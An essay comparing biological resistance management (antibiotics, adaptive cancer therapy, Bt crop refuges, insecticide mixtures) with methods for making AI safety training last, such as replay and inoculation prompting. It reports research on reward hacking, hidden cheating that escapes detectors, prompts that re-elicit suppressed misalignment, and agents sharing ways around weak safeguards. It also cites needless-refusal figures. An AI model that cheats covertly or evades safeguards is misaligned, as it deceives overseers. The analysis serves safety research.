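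A drug can favour resistant bacteria without killing susceptible ones. It only has to slow the susceptible bacteria by more than the resistance mutation slows the resistant ones. At a thirtieth of the inhibitory concentration, for example, the antibiotic tetracycline reduced the growth of susceptible bacteria by about 15% and had no visible effect on resistant ones.

New mutants could also arise under such weak pressure. Gullberg and colleagues kept 20 initially susceptible populations at a quarter of the inhibitory concentration of streptomycin. After 400 generations, all 20 included bacteria that could withstand more than eight times the original inhibitory concentration. At a tenth of the inhibitory concentration of ciprofloxacin, only five of 20 populations had developed even low-level resistance after 500 generations. Weak pressure also favours mutations that reduce fitness little or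 not at all, because susceptible bacteria survive and outcompete less fit mutants.

The concentration at which an antibiotic starts to select for resistance varies too much between drugs for a general rule about trace amounts. *Evolution of antibiotic resistance at low antibiotic concentrations* (Stanton, Murray and colleagues, 2020) found that ciprofloxacin selected for a resistance-related gene at about the levels measured in the environment. Macrolides, a class of antibiotics, did so only at 10 to 100 times their measured levels.

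### Keeping sensitive cancer cells alive

Adaptive therapy uses competition deliberately. The doctor stops treatment while many drug-sensitive cancer cells are still alive, so that they hold back the resistant ones, and resumes it when the tumour has grown back. In a standard model of competition, the growth rate of each resistant cell is proportional to

1 − (*x*<sub>R</sub> + α*x*<sub>S</sub>) / *K*

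where *x*<sub>R</sub> and *x*<sub>S</sub> are the numbers of resistant and sensitive cells, *K* is the number that the available space and nutrients can support, and α is how strongly a sensitive cell hinders a resistant one. Take 100 resistant cells, 8,000 sensitive ones, room for 10,000 and α = 1. The expression equals 0.19. Killing all the sensitive cells raises it to 0.99, so the resistant ones grow about five times as fast. Killing half of them raises it to 0.59, which is already three times the original rate.

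*Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone* (Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2022) reports a small trial in men with advanced prostate cancer. Abiraterone blocks the production of testosterone, which many prostate cancers need to grow. The doctors tracked each tumour by measuring PSA, a protein in the blood. They stopped the drug when PSA had fallen by half and restarted it when PSA returned to its original level.

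The 17 patients in the trial received adaptive therapy, and the researchers compared them with 16 who took the drug continuously. The adaptive patients went a median of 33.5 months before scans showed the cancer progressing, compared with 14.3 months for the continuous group. Their median survival was 58.5 months, compared with 31.3. Their death rate was 0.41 times that of the continuous group (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.83). On average, they were off the drug 46% of the time.

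These are large differences, but the researchers did not assign patients to the groups at random. They found the comparison patients by searching the same hospital's records for men who met the entry requirements and had chosen standard treatment. Men who choose an experimental schedule with frequent check-ups may differ in ways that also affect survival. The measure of progression also favoured the adaptive group, because a patient whose cancer progressed while he was off the drug could restart it and, if he responded, return to the adaptive schedule and continue his time in the trial. This bias in measuring progression can't explain the difference in survival.

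Mistry (2021), in *On the reporting and analysis of a cancer evolutionary adaptive dosing trial*, criticised an earlier report on the first 11 patients for omitting patient details and making improper comparisons with historical controls. He argued that patients should stay on continuous treatment until a randomised trial showed adaptive dosing to be better. The 2022 report gives more details about the patients, and the two groups look similar in age, tumour grade and initial PSA, but a randomised trial is still needed.

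*Systems biology successes and areas for opportunity in prostate cancer* reports that earlier trials of a similar idea, intermittent hormone treatment, found little or no difference in cancer outcomes compared with continuous treatment. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the first eight months of one large trial, when treatment was uninterrupted. In their simulations, this nearly wiped out the sensitive cells. Their explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after the results were known.

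The randomised ANZadapt trial is comparing adaptive with continuous use of abiraterone or a similar drug. Its registry entry, *Comparing treatment strategies for advanced prostate cancer*, gives a planned enrolment of 168 men. ANZUP, the cancer trials group that lists the trial, describes it as in follow-up.

Results in other cancers are mixed. *Adaptive Therapy Exploits Fitness Deficits in Chemotherapy-Resistant Ovarian Cancer* (Hockings, Lakatos and colleagues, 2025) found that adaptive dosing of carboplatin worked better than standard dosing because the resistant cells were less fit. A 2026 mouse study, *Density dependence and evolvability limit adaptive therapy in non-small cell lung cancer*, reports limits to adaptive therapy in lung tumours.

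### Whether stronger alignment rebounds faster

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, report a result that resembles the case against strong pressure. They trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. The good behaviour was writing positive film reviews in one task and giving safe replies in the other. Models trained on more good examples scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster under the reverse training and ended up lower.

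Ji and colleagues call the tendency to return to pretrained behaviour "elasticity" and the fast return "rebound". Rebound was also stronger in larger models, across sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion weights, and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining. A model that starts with a higher score has further to fall, which could explain some of the speed of the fall but not why the final score is lower.

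Their explanation compares the training datasets to springs joined end to end. The same force stretches a weak spring more than a stiff one, and they argue that further training likewise does more damage to what the model learned from a smaller dataset:

*F* ∝ (size of dataset) × (change in the model's fit to it)

If the pretraining data are 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data changes 1,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. This might explain why alignment is fragile. But the same rule seems to imply that the fit to a larger alignment dataset should change less, so it doesn't obviously explain why models with more alignment training rebounded faster.

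*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the rebound finding to individual training examples. It argues that reversion comes mainly from examples whose new targets differ most from what the aligned model would have predicted.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) tested the original claim more closely in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* and got a different result. They gave base models safety training of different lengths, then reversed it. The models returned quickly to their starting level however long the first stage had lasted. Extra training apparently didn't make the safe behaviour last longer, but it did no harm either. The same happened when the researchers first taught models to misbehave and then trained them on harmless answers.

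The variety of the training data mattered more. Huang and colleagues made four sets of safe answers, ranging from a single fixed template to answers in many styles. Models trained on the narrower sets lost their safety faster, even when compared from equal starting safety scores. This also happened when the second stage used ordinary instructions unrelated to safety.

Their theory suggests a reason. In its simplest form, for one-word answers, part of each update depends only on the model's current behaviour. It changes the probability *p* of a good answer in proportion to

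*p*(1 − *p*) × [(1 − *p*)*B* − *pG*]

*G* and *B* measure how concentrated the good and bad answers are, respectively. *G* is 1 if every good answer is the same word and 0.1 if the good answers are spread evenly over ten words. A large *G* pulls a well-behaved model back harder. When *G* and *B* are equal, the pull is strongest at *p* = 0.79 and about a tenth as strong at *p* = 0.99. So even this theory, which predicts rebound, doesn't imply that the best-behaved model slips fastest.

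When Huang and colleagues reversed the training and then repeated the first stage, models that had originally trained for longer relearned faster, even when they started from similar scores. This would help a developer restore refusals. It is dangerous when the first stage taught harmful behaviour, because a model that seems to have lost that behaviour may need only a few steps of malicious training to regain it.

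In other experiments, more strongly suppressed behaviour did not always return faster. After harmless fine-tuning in Guo and colleagues' tests, models trained on about 10,000 extra refusals were safer than ordinary models in five of eight comparisons and less safe in three. PEARL suppressed cheating in gpt-oss-20b most strongly and also kept it rarest after further training. What the model does during suppression training may matter more than the amount of training.

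### Competition without eradication

The argument for strong pressure depends on eradication, because dead microbes can't produce mutants. A model has no population to eradicate, and the probability of a suppressed behaviour never reaches exactly zero. However rare the behaviour has become, someone can still supply examples of it.

Competition carries over better, because a model's probabilities must add up to 1, so a penalty that makes one answer less likely makes others more likely. Suppose a model answers honestly 50% of the time, cheats openly 49% of the time and cheats in a hidden way 1% of the time. Both kinds of cheating earn more reward than honesty, so each idealised update from the previous section doubles their weight and leaves the weight of honest answers unchanged. A detector catches only open cheating. A weak penalty reduces the multiplier for open cheating from 2 to 1.5, and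 a strong one reduces it to 0.5. After ten updates, the shares are as follows.

| Penalty on open cheating | Honest | Open cheating | Hidden cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 97.9% | 2.0% |
| Weak | 1.3% | 72.5% | 26.3% |
| Strong | 4.7% | Under 0.1% | 95.3% |

This is competitive release in a model. Open cheating had kept hidden cheating rare until the strong penalty removed open cheating. The weak penalty holds back hidden cheating, much as adaptive therapy holds back resistant cells, but nearly all the answers are still dishonest. Doctors accept a similar compromise in advanced prostate cancer because they can't cure it. A developer can often change the reward instead. If honesty earned as much reward as hidden cheating, eliminating open cheating would raise hidden cheating only from 1% to about 2%, because honest answers would take up almost all the freed probability.

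If the penalty is too small or the detector misses too much, cheating still earns more reward on average than not cheating, so the penalty slows the growth of cheating without reversing it. The example's figures are only a calculation, and they apply only while the penalty is in force. In most of the rebound experiments the penalty was no longer in force, so the faster return that Ji and colleagues observed is probably not competitive release.

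Very strong suppression can damage a model's general ability, much as a high dose of a drug can be toxic. Gradient ascent, for example, left Qwen3-4B barely able to answer questions. As with a drug, the usable range is therefore limited at one end by how much of the behaviour is acceptable and at the other by the loss of general ability. Day and Read could recommend testing only the two ends of the range because experiments so often find a single peak in resistance. Nobody has established the shape of the curve for models, so a developer would need to test several strengths of suppression in between, giving each model the same further training.

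### Weak safeguards as practice

Chassang draws a different lesson from antibiotics, citing Gullberg and colleagues. He argues that an uncontained agent repeatedly exposed to weak safeguards can learn to get around them, and that its methods can then spread to other agents through files, prompts or code. He concludes that laboratories running agents under weak security put everyone else at risk. He offers this as an analogy and does not support it with an experiment.

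The bacteria in Gullberg's experiments adapted because slightly fitter mutants left more descendants over hundreds of generations, not because individual bacteria learned. An AI agent benefits from practice only if what worked is preserved, either by further training that rewards the successful attempt or by notes that later agents can read. Otherwise the next copy starts from the same point, because ordinary use does not change a model's weights.

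The agents in the Hugging Face incident did have such notes, on their message board. Chassang describes how an agent that joined the board about ten hours after it began found an earlier agent's research on cheating and accepted that agent's mistaken belief about how the task was scored. This doesn't show that agents learn more from a weak safeguard than from a strong one that occasionally fails, and a rare success against a strong safeguard might be more useful to copy. Chassang's advice includes tracking the files a misbehaving agent has created or read and keeping them from other agents, which would stop agents from learning this way however strong the safeguard is.

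## Leaving part of the population unselected

Resistance management for Bt crops combines a very high dose of toxin with an area that gets none. Farmers plant part of their land with non-Bt plants as a refuge where susceptible insects survive and breed. The refuge supplies susceptible mates for resistant insects, whereas adaptive therapy keeps susceptible cancer cells alive to compete with resistant ones.

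Mating helps most when resistance is recessive, meaning that a resistance allele (a protective version of a gene) saves only insects with two copies. While the allele is rare, almost every insect that carries it has just one copy. Sappington calls a crop high-dose if it kills all or almost all of these insects. The few insects with two copies that survive on the crop then mostly mate with susceptible moths from the refuge. Their offspring inherit one copy each and die if they feed on the crop.

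### One generation in numbers

Suppose that ten million larvae hatch in an area where a tenth of the crop is refuge, and that 0.1% of the gene's copies are resistant. With random mating, one larva in a million has two resistant copies (0.001 × 0.001) and about one in 500 has a single resistant copy (2 × 0.001 × 0.999). The nine million larvae on Bt plants include nine with two resistant copies and about 18,000 with one. Suppose also, for simplicity, that all one million larvae in the refuge survive.

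If the crop kills everything except the two-copy insects, nine resistant insects emerge from it and meet a million from the refuge. The refuge insects carry 2,000 resistant copies among two million, and the nine survivors add 18:

(2,000 + 18) / (2,000,000 + 18) ≈ 0.1009%

The resistance allele has barely become more common. Without a refuge, only the ten insects in the area with two copies of it would survive, and the whole next generation would be resistant.

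The dose matters as much as the refuge. If the dose lets half of the single-copy carriers survive on the crop, they add nearly 9,000 resistant copies, and the allele's frequency rises more than fivefold in one generation, to 0.55%. With a 10% refuge, the allele then passes 1% in the second generation, whereas a fully recessive allele takes about 100 generations to reach 1%. Doubling the refuge to 20% more than doubles the time a fully recessive allele takes.

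These figures apply when moths from the crop and the refuge mix freely. If resistant moths mate with one another first, more of their offspring inherit two copies of the resistance allele. Early North American rules for Bt maize therefore required a refuge of at least 20% within 0.8 km of the Bt field. In Sappington's account of the European corn borer in Canada, alleles for resistance to one of the toxins were not rare to begin with, and small isolated fields, single-toxin crops and missing refuges then seem to have allowed resistance to spread in Nova Scotia.

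### Pink bollworm in three countries

The pink bollworm is a moth whose larvae eat the seeds inside cotton bolls. *Molecular Genetic Basis of Lab- and Field-Selected Bt Resistance in Pink Bollworm* (Fabrick, Li and colleagues, 2023) compares the very different results of growing Bt cotton against it in the three largest cotton-producing countries. In Arizona, ordinary cotton made up more than 25% of the crop every year from 1996 to 2005, and the pest stayed susceptible to Bt cotton. From 2006, regulators let Arizona farmers drop their refuges of ordinary cotton as part of an eradication programme that released huge numbers of sterile moths. The US Department of Agriculture declared the pest eradicated from the country's cotton-growing areas in 2018.

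India required a 20% refuge, but farmers did not comply. Researchers found resistance in insects collected in 2008, six years after legal planting began. Seed companies had introduced cotton with two toxins in 2006, and by 2015 the pest had widespread practical resistance to the two-toxin cotton as well.

China never required refuges. In the Yangtze River Valley, ordinary cotton made up more than 37% of the crop until 2006, when it fell to 16%. The first signs of resistance appeared two years later, according to *Increased Frequency of Pink Bollworm Resistance to Bt Toxin Cry1Ac in China*. From 2010, many farmers switched to seed from second-generation hybrids of Bt and ordinary cotton. About a quarter of these seeds lack the Bt gene, so every field sown with them contained a scattered refuge. The pink bollworm's susceptibility to Bt cotton recovered between 2011 and 2015 and persisted in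 2017.

Nobody assigned these countries to different policies, and they differ in many other ways. One rival explanation is that the pest probably originated in or near India and had more genetic variety there. Fabrick and colleagues argue against this because resistance to each toxin involves the same gene in Indian field populations as in American and Chinese strains bred for resistance. The recovery in China is harder to attribute to differences between countries, since it happened in one region with the same pest and toxin. Resistance was also completely recessive in 17 tests on American and Chinese strains, which meets the strategy's main condition.

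### A refuge against dominant resistance

Evidence on refuges under much worse conditions comes from the cotton bollworm, another moth. In *Refuges of conventional host plants counter dominant resistance of cotton bollworm* (2023), Guan, Dai and colleagues tracked a mutation that gives considerable protection with a single copy. Its frequency in northern China rose from 0.1% in 2006 to 10% in 2016. They expected it to keep climbing quickly, but it was still 10% in 2020.

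Unlike the pink bollworm, this species eats many crops, and in China only cotton contains Bt toxins. Between 2010 and 2019 farmers cut the area of cotton by 78%, apparently because other crops paid better. Maize and other host plants then made up more of the insect's food. Weighting each crop by how many moths it produces, Guan and colleagues estimate that the effective refuge rose from an average of 66% before 2016 to 85% afterwards.

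A simulation supported this explanation. With no refuge, the mutation passed 75% by 2007, and with only ordinary cotton as a refuge, it did so by 2009. When all the host plants counted as refuge, it reached 13% in 2020, close to the real figure. Insecticide spraying changed in the wrong direction to explain the halt. The simulation depends on laboratory estimates of how well each type of insect survives, but the results of the three versions differ so much that modest errors in those estimates wouldn't change the conclusion.

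A refuge can't remove dominant alleles by mating, because the offspring survive on the crop. It can still dilute them. If every carrier survives on Bt plants and every other insect dies there, the frequency of a rare allele multiplies each generation by

1 / (refuge's share of the population)

Resistance grows by a factor of 10 with a 10% refuge, about 1.5 with 66% and about 1.2 with 85%. With the two larger refuges, growth is slow enough that even a moderate disadvantage for resistant pests on ordinary plants can cancel it, but the refuge then has to cover most of the landscape.

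### Who plants the refuge

Farmers who plant a refuge lose part of the crop there to insects. The susceptible moths a refuge produces protect every Bt field within flying distance, including those of neighbours who plant no refuge. Each farmer therefore has a reason to leave the planting to others, so regulators in several countries made refuges compulsory.

Compliance with refuge requirements has varied widely. *A Primer for Using Transgenic Insecticidal Cotton in Developing Countries* reports that in Arizona, where the minimum refuge was 5% of the area of each Bt field, 70% to 100% of Bt fields complied, depending on the region. In India, 94% of all cotton was Bt cotton in 2019, so even if every other field had served as a refuge, refuges would have made up only 6% of the total instead of the required 20%.

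Regulators have few ways to change farmers' behaviour. The PPDC Resistance Management Workgroup's *Report of the Second Resistance Management Workgroup* (2024), written for the US Environmental Protection Agency, identifies product labels and the terms of registration as the only two real regulatory tools for managing pesticide resistance. For maize that produces several toxins, North American regulators now let companies mix 5% ordinary seed into the bag, so that farmers can't skip planting a refuge. Sappington warns that this works better for some pests than others, and may work poorly for moths that leave the field before mating.

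Both Chinese successes came about without a rule requiring refuges. Farmers planted hybrid cotton seed because it was cheaper and gave higher yields, and they grew less cotton because that made economic sense. A refuge seems most reliable when the farmer would choose it anyway or cannot leave it out.

### Replay in small networks

The closest practice in AI training is replay, where developers mix earlier training data into later training. Part of each update then keeps reinforcing the earlier behaviour.

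Brennan and colleagues tested this on very small neural networks that had to choose between completing a task and observing a rule. The networks first trained for 20,000 rounds in an environment that reflected human judgments. In 60 of its 144 situations, people never rewarded breaking the rule. The networks then trained for another 3,000 rounds in which only completing the task earned a reward. Without replay, each update used only the latest round, while with full replay, updates drew at random from everything the network had seen.

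One type of network learned to predict which action the environment would reward. Without replay, its probability of breaking the rule in those 60 situations rose from under 0.007 to 0.999 within 500 rounds. With full replay, it was only about 0.12 after all 3,000 rounds. A second type learned by repeating its own rewarded actions. It always broke the rule after task-only training without replay, but with full replay its probability of doing so was at most 0.0001.

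The two types of network differ because they use the same record in different ways. By the end, each situation had come up about 139 times under human judgment and 21 times in the task-only stage, so about 13% of the record favoured breaking the rule. The first type breaks the rule at about that rate. The second chooses whichever action the record favours overall, so it follows the rule, though it would presumably start breaking it if the contrary cases became the majority.

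This was also a very large amount of replay, with the original rounds still making up 87% of the data at the end. When Brennan and colleagues limited replay to the latest 2,000 rounds, the first type of network adapted to the new rewards almost 20 times as fast as with full replay. Replay also preserves bad behaviour as well as good. Networks of this type that began with 2,000 task-only rounds still broke the rule about 10% of the time after 20,000 rounds of human judgment with full replay. Without replay, they fell below that level within about 30 rounds.

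### Replay in language models

Brennan and colleagues propose a similar experiment on a language model but have not run it. Other researchers have tested much smaller amounts of replay on refusals. Fang, Zhou and Chen (*GR-SAP*, 2026) fine-tuned four models on five ordinary tasks, such as school maths and medical questions, with safety examples making up 10% of the data. Their method was to have each model write safety-related requests and answer them, then use a second model to find the unsafe answers and replace those with safe ones. They compared the results with those from using two public safety datasets. The figures are the percentages of harmful answers after fine-tuning, averaged over the five tasks.

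| Model | No safety data | Model's own examples | Aegis dataset | BeaverTails dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 2.53 | 14.01 |
| Llama 3 | 6.28 | 0.58 | 3.62 | 31.60 |
| Qwen2.5 | 16.41 | 10.70 | 11.78 | 42.21 |
| Mistral | 45.54 | 13.68 | 12.81 | 43.42 |

The choice of examples matters more than whether there are any. Adding BeaverTails made three of the four models far worse than adding nothing. The models' own examples helped all four. Performance on the new task usually fell by less than one percentage point, although Mistral lost nine points on one task.

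Some of this improvement goes beyond preserving old behaviour, and Llama 3 learned to refuse more than it originally did. On one set of requests, it gave harmful answers 10.5% of the time before fine-tuning and under 1% after fine-tuning with its own corrected examples.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, separated the two effects. They trained Mistral and Llama models on three tasks in succession, adding the same 500 safety examples to each task's 5,000. The training loss had three parts:

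*L* = task loss + β × (error on the supplied safe answers) + α × (difference from the original model's outputs)

Setting α to zero trains the model on the supplied answers, while setting β to zero trains it only to keep responding to those examples as it did before fine-tuning. Trained on the supplied answers, Mistral complied with harmful requests 51.1 percentage points less often than the original model, but refused 53.4 points more of the harmless requests that looked dangerous. Training it to match the original outputs reduced harmful compliance by 5.4 points and raised needless refusals by 5.1. Llama showed the same contrast. Scores on the new tasks stayed similar, so a developer who checked only those would miss the needless refusals.

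*DataRx* (2026) found that raising the share of safety data in training usually made models refuse more harmless requests, and in some cases also increased harmful answers. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which training data with about 5% refusals was often enough for models to respond safely to about 95% of harmful prompts. This doesn't always hold, since mixing in refusals helped only partly in the 2023 tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

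Mixing in other data can also hide misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the mix, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to general questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt asked for them as a Python string, a format that resembles the code examples. This is indirect evidence about replay, because the added data was ordinary conversation rather than earlier safety training. Still, tests of replay should include prompts that resemble the new training data, because general questions may miss most of the misalignment.

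### How replay differs from a refuge

Refuges and replay both keep some of the old conditions in place, but they work for different reasons. A refuge supplies susceptible insects for resistant ones to mate with, and a small refuge works only if resistance is recessive and the dose kills insects carrying one copy of the resistance gene. Replay doesn't depend on these conditions. It adds a term to each update that can pull the weights back towards the earlier behaviour whether the unwanted behaviour is rare or common. The refuge sizes in farming regulations therefore can't be used to estimate how much replay data a model needs.

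Refuges and replay are most alike in that both work by dilution. A large refuge slows the spread of a dominant resistance allele by making Bt plants a small part of the insects' habitat, and full replay slowed rule-breaking by making the task-only rounds a small part of the network's training data. But the toxin doesn't affect insects in a refuge, whereas replayed and new examples change the same weights. The two sets of examples may conflict, or the model may learn to tell them apart and behave differently in each setting, as GPT-4o did with code.

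Holding a model close to its old behaviour everywhere can prevent it from learning new tasks. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that a general penalty on departing from the original outputs kept a model from learning more than the first level of an algebra task, while mixing in other data did not. Replay restricts the model less because it applies only to the replayed examples, so it may not protect behaviour those examples don't cover.

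### Who would supply the replay data

A developer updating its own model can replay the original safety data, but customers usually don't have it. Fang and colleagues say that developers rarely disclose this data even when they release the weights, and of their four models only OLMo 2 came with its training data. For OLMo 2, the model's own examples worked about as well as the original data, with 0.50% harmful answers compared with 0.60%. A willing customer can therefore manage without the developer's help, at least for refusals.

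The incentives are like those for refuges. Whoever fine-tunes the model pays for the extra training and gets a model that may refuse more harmless requests, while much of the benefit goes to other people. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could add the safety examples itself, much as seed companies mix ordinary seed into the bag. Nobody can add them on users' behalf when people download a model and train it on their own computers. Some of these users will include safety examples if they are easy to get and cost little, but a person who wants to remove the refusals will leave the examples out.

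### Permitting a behaviour in a marked context

The other candidate is inoculation prompting. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that permits or requests an unwanted behaviour, then removes the instruction when the model is deployed. Developers hope the model will associate the behaviour with the instruction and not show it without it. Two teams tested the idea at the same time, in papers with the same main title.

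In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, the finished model answered in English but still often used capitals. They then trained GPT-4.1 on three datasets that normally cause broad misalignment, including one of insecure code. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts nearly eliminated the broad misalignment, although the models still learned the narrow habits in the data. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad examples less surprising, which reduces the pressure during training to change the model's general behaviour.

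In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model only on programming answers that cheated by writing in the value a visible test expected. With two of the four instructions tested, the trained model solved more problems honestly than it had before training. Instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training generally worked better. But the developer has to know about the behaviour in advance, and early results suggested that the protection weakens with longer training. Inoculation also made two of the six models tested more likely to misbehave when asked.

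The larger problem is that inoculated models can still produce the behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers to personal questions that matched Hitler's biography, inoculating some models by including the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. When tested, models trained without inoculation claimed to be Hitler in 31% of answers. Most inoculated models did so in 1% of answers or fewer, but the rate was close to 100% when the instruction was present. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, often triggered the persona.

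In a different test, training models on their own answers reduced misaligned answers, though not for every model. When the original instruction was present, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 12% of the time after training on its own answers, compared with about 22% after training on another model's. This is relevant to Anthropic, which has used inoculation prompting in production reinforcement learning, where models probably train on their own answers.

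A prompt can bring the behaviour back without repeating the instruction. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the effect was stronger when a prompt brought the model's internal activity closer to its state under the instruction. This internal similarity predicted the effect better than similarity of wording did. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) marked the permitted context with an invented token, but misalignment still often returned when a prompt negated the marked instruction.

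*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports the objection that some of the apparent suppression may come simply from changing the prompt between training and testing. This can't be the whole explanation, because both original teams found that unrelated instructions worked much less well.

A refuge protects the crop only because insects leave it and breed with those outside. Inoculation depends on the opposite, since it works only if the behaviour stays in the context that permits it. The success of refuges in cotton fields is therefore no evidence for inoculation. A company that runs its own model can keep the original instruction out of its prompts, but anyone who downloads the weights can search for a prompt that brings the behaviour back without further training.

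## Using several controls together, in turn or in different places

A second control can also protect the first. Madgwick and Kanitz (2022), in *Beyond redundant kill*, distinguish four ways of using two insecticides. In a sequence, farmers use one until it fails and then switch to the other. In a rotation, they alternate the two on a schedule, before either has failed. In a mosaic, they use both at the same time in different places, so an insect meets only one. In a mixture, any insect that meets one also meets the other. A Bt crop that makes several toxins, which entomologists call a pyramid, is a mixture.

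Sequences need no planning, since they happen whenever people use one product until it stops working and then switch to another. Blumstein and colleagues say they are the most widely used of the four patterns but are rarely effective. A developer who replaces a filter each time users get past it is also following a sequence.

### The argument for mixtures

Suppose one insect in 100,000 has a mutation that protects it from insecticide A, and one in 100,000 has a different mutation that protects it from insecticide B. If the two mutations are independent, one insect in ten billion has both. A field of ten million insects would then contain about 100 that resist A and 100 that resist B, but would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing one that resists both. In a mixture, each insecticide kills the insects that resist only the other, which biologists call redundant kill.

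The argument assumes that no single mechanism defeats both insecticides, that each insecticide kills insects that resist the other, and that resistance to both is still rare when farmers start using the mixture.

Madgwick and Kanitz use a simple model to show how much the second premise matters. The time until resistance genes make up half the population is

*T* = *C* / ln(*w*<sub>R</sub> / *w*<sub>S</sub>)

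where *C* depends on how rare resistance is at the start, and *w*<sub>R</sub> and *w*<sub>S</sub> are the survival rates of resistant and susceptible insects. Let *x* be the share of insects exposed and *m* the share of exposed susceptible insects that each insecticide kills. With one insecticide, *w*<sub>R</sub> = 1 and *w*<sub>S</sub> = 1 − *xm*. In a mixture, an insect that resists one insecticide can still die from the other, so *w*<sub>R</sub> = 1 − *xm* and *w*<sub>S</sub> = 1 − *x*(1 − (1 − *m*)<sup>2</sup>). A sequence lasts for 2*T*, because farmers use up the insecticides one after the other. If one gene copy in a billion is resistant at the start, the formulas give these lifetimes in generations:

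| Insects exposed | Killed by each insecticide | Sequence | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 144 | 114 |
| 50% | 90% | 69 | 243 |
| 90% | 90% | 25 | 37 |
| 100% | 90% | 18 | 9 |

The mixture works best when both insecticides are highly effective and many insects escape exposure. If each insecticide kills only half of the exposed insects, too many of those that resist one survive the other. The mixture also does poorly when every insect is exposed. Then 10% of the insects that resist one insecticide survive, compared with 1% of those that resist neither, so resistance to one still gives a tenfold advantage, and both insecticides fail at the same time. Unexposed insects reduce that advantage, much as a refuge does.

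Madgwick and Kanitz conclude that the best possible mixture always outlasts the alternatives in theory, though not necessarily in practice. Both work for Syngenta, which sells insecticides.

### Why the models disagree

Most published models have favoured mixtures over rotations. *Optimal management strategy of insecticide resistance under various insect life histories* (Sudo, Takahashi and colleagues, 2017) cites a review of 16 theoretical papers by the REX Consortium, a group of resistance researchers. Mixtures did better in 14 of the papers, rotation did better in one, and one was inconclusive. But in *The effect of linkage disequilibrium on the evolution of resistance* (Li, Kanitz and Madgwick, 2026), rotation did better in about 74% of runs, although two of its authors had argued for mixtures four years earlier.

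These figures measure different things. The REX Consortium counted papers, each with conditions its authors had chosen. Li and colleagues drew 14 settings at random, including kill rates from 0% to 100%, and kept the combinations in which resistance would spread. Many of their runs therefore involve insecticides too weak for farmers to use, and they warn readers not to rely on the overall percentage. Where both insecticides were highly effective and exposure was low, mixtures did better in their model, as in the table above.

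The 74% also comes from a version of the model in which a resistance gene never disappears, however rare it is. When Li and colleagues let rare genes die out by chance, rotation did better in 58% of cases and mixtures in 38%. They also tested an old worry that mixtures would favour insects with both resistance genes so strongly that double resistance would spread quickly. That advantage made almost no difference, because each gene had already become common on its own by the time many insects had both.

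Differences in terminology can make the models seem further apart than they are. Sudo and colleagues used one number for both the kill rate and the exposure, so a deadly spray that misses a tenth of the insects counts as having "incomplete" efficacy. Their finding that mixtures did best when efficacy was incomplete therefore conflicts less with Li and colleagues than it seems to. In their simulations, mixtures also did best when some insects moved between treated and untreated areas before mating. Rotation did best when efficacy was high and the insects both moved and met the insecticide before mating.

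Whether rotation outperforms sequences sometimes depends on a rule in the simulation. In *Insecticide resistance management strategies for public health control of mosquitoes*, rotation did badly when the same insecticide couldn't be used twice in a row, because the run ended once no other insecticide was left to switch to. When the remaining insecticide could stay in use, rotation generally lasted longer than sequences.

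Li, Sudo, Madgwick and their colleagues all assume in their models that an insect needs a separate gene to resist each insecticide. Farmers can't count on this, because some organisms have a single mechanism that protects them from several chemicals.

### Generalist resistance in blackgrass

Blackgrass is a weed that grows among wheat. For *Evolution of generalist resistance to herbicide mixtures reveals a trade-off* (2020), Comont, Lowe and colleagues collected seeds from blackgrass populations in 132 fields across England. They tested the plants against three herbicides in a glasshouse and compared the results with each field's spraying history. They found that 79% of the populations resisted all three herbicides.

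The plants had two kinds of resistance. Specialist resistance comes from a mutation in the protein that a herbicide targets, so it protects only against herbicides that target that protein. Generalist resistance comes from enzymes that break down several kinds of herbicide. Comont and colleagues estimated generalist resistance from the level of one protein associated with it.

Where farmers had used more mixtures, specialist mutations were rarer but the generalist protein was more abundant. Only specialist mutations gave resistance to cycloxydim, and fewer plants survived it in fields with a history of mixtures. Both kinds of resistance protected plants against the other two herbicides. Survival of those two was unrelated to the use of mixtures, apparently because the decrease in specialist mutations and the increase in the generalist protein cancelled out.

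The farmers chose their own herbicides, so this is an association. Some may have turned to mixtures because they already had resistant weeds, but that wouldn't explain why specialist mutations were rarer in their fields. The statistical evidence linking mixtures to the generalist protein was also modest (*p* = 0.04). However, experiments on other organisms support a causal explanation. Comont and colleagues cite one in which bacteria exposed to two antibiotics together evolved resistance to many drugs, while bacteria exposed to one evolved narrower resistance.

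Generalist resistance can be very broad. Cutti, Patterson and colleagues (2026), in *From knowledge to action*, describe a ryegrass in which increased activity of a single gene gives resistance to herbicides that work in five different ways. They still regard mixtures and rotations as the most practical strategies, but argue that farmers should choose herbicides according to the resistance mechanism in the field.

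A laboratory experiment shows how much it matters which controls are combined. In *Are Efficient-Dose Mixtures a Solution to Reduce Fungicide Load* (Ballu, Deredec and colleagues, 2021), a wheat fungus evolved under three fungicides, alone and in every combination. The researchers set the doses so that each treatment initially stopped 90% of growth, which meant using less of each fungicide in a mixture. Carbendazim alone failed after eight weekly cycles and prothioconazole alone after nine, but a mixture of the two failed after five.

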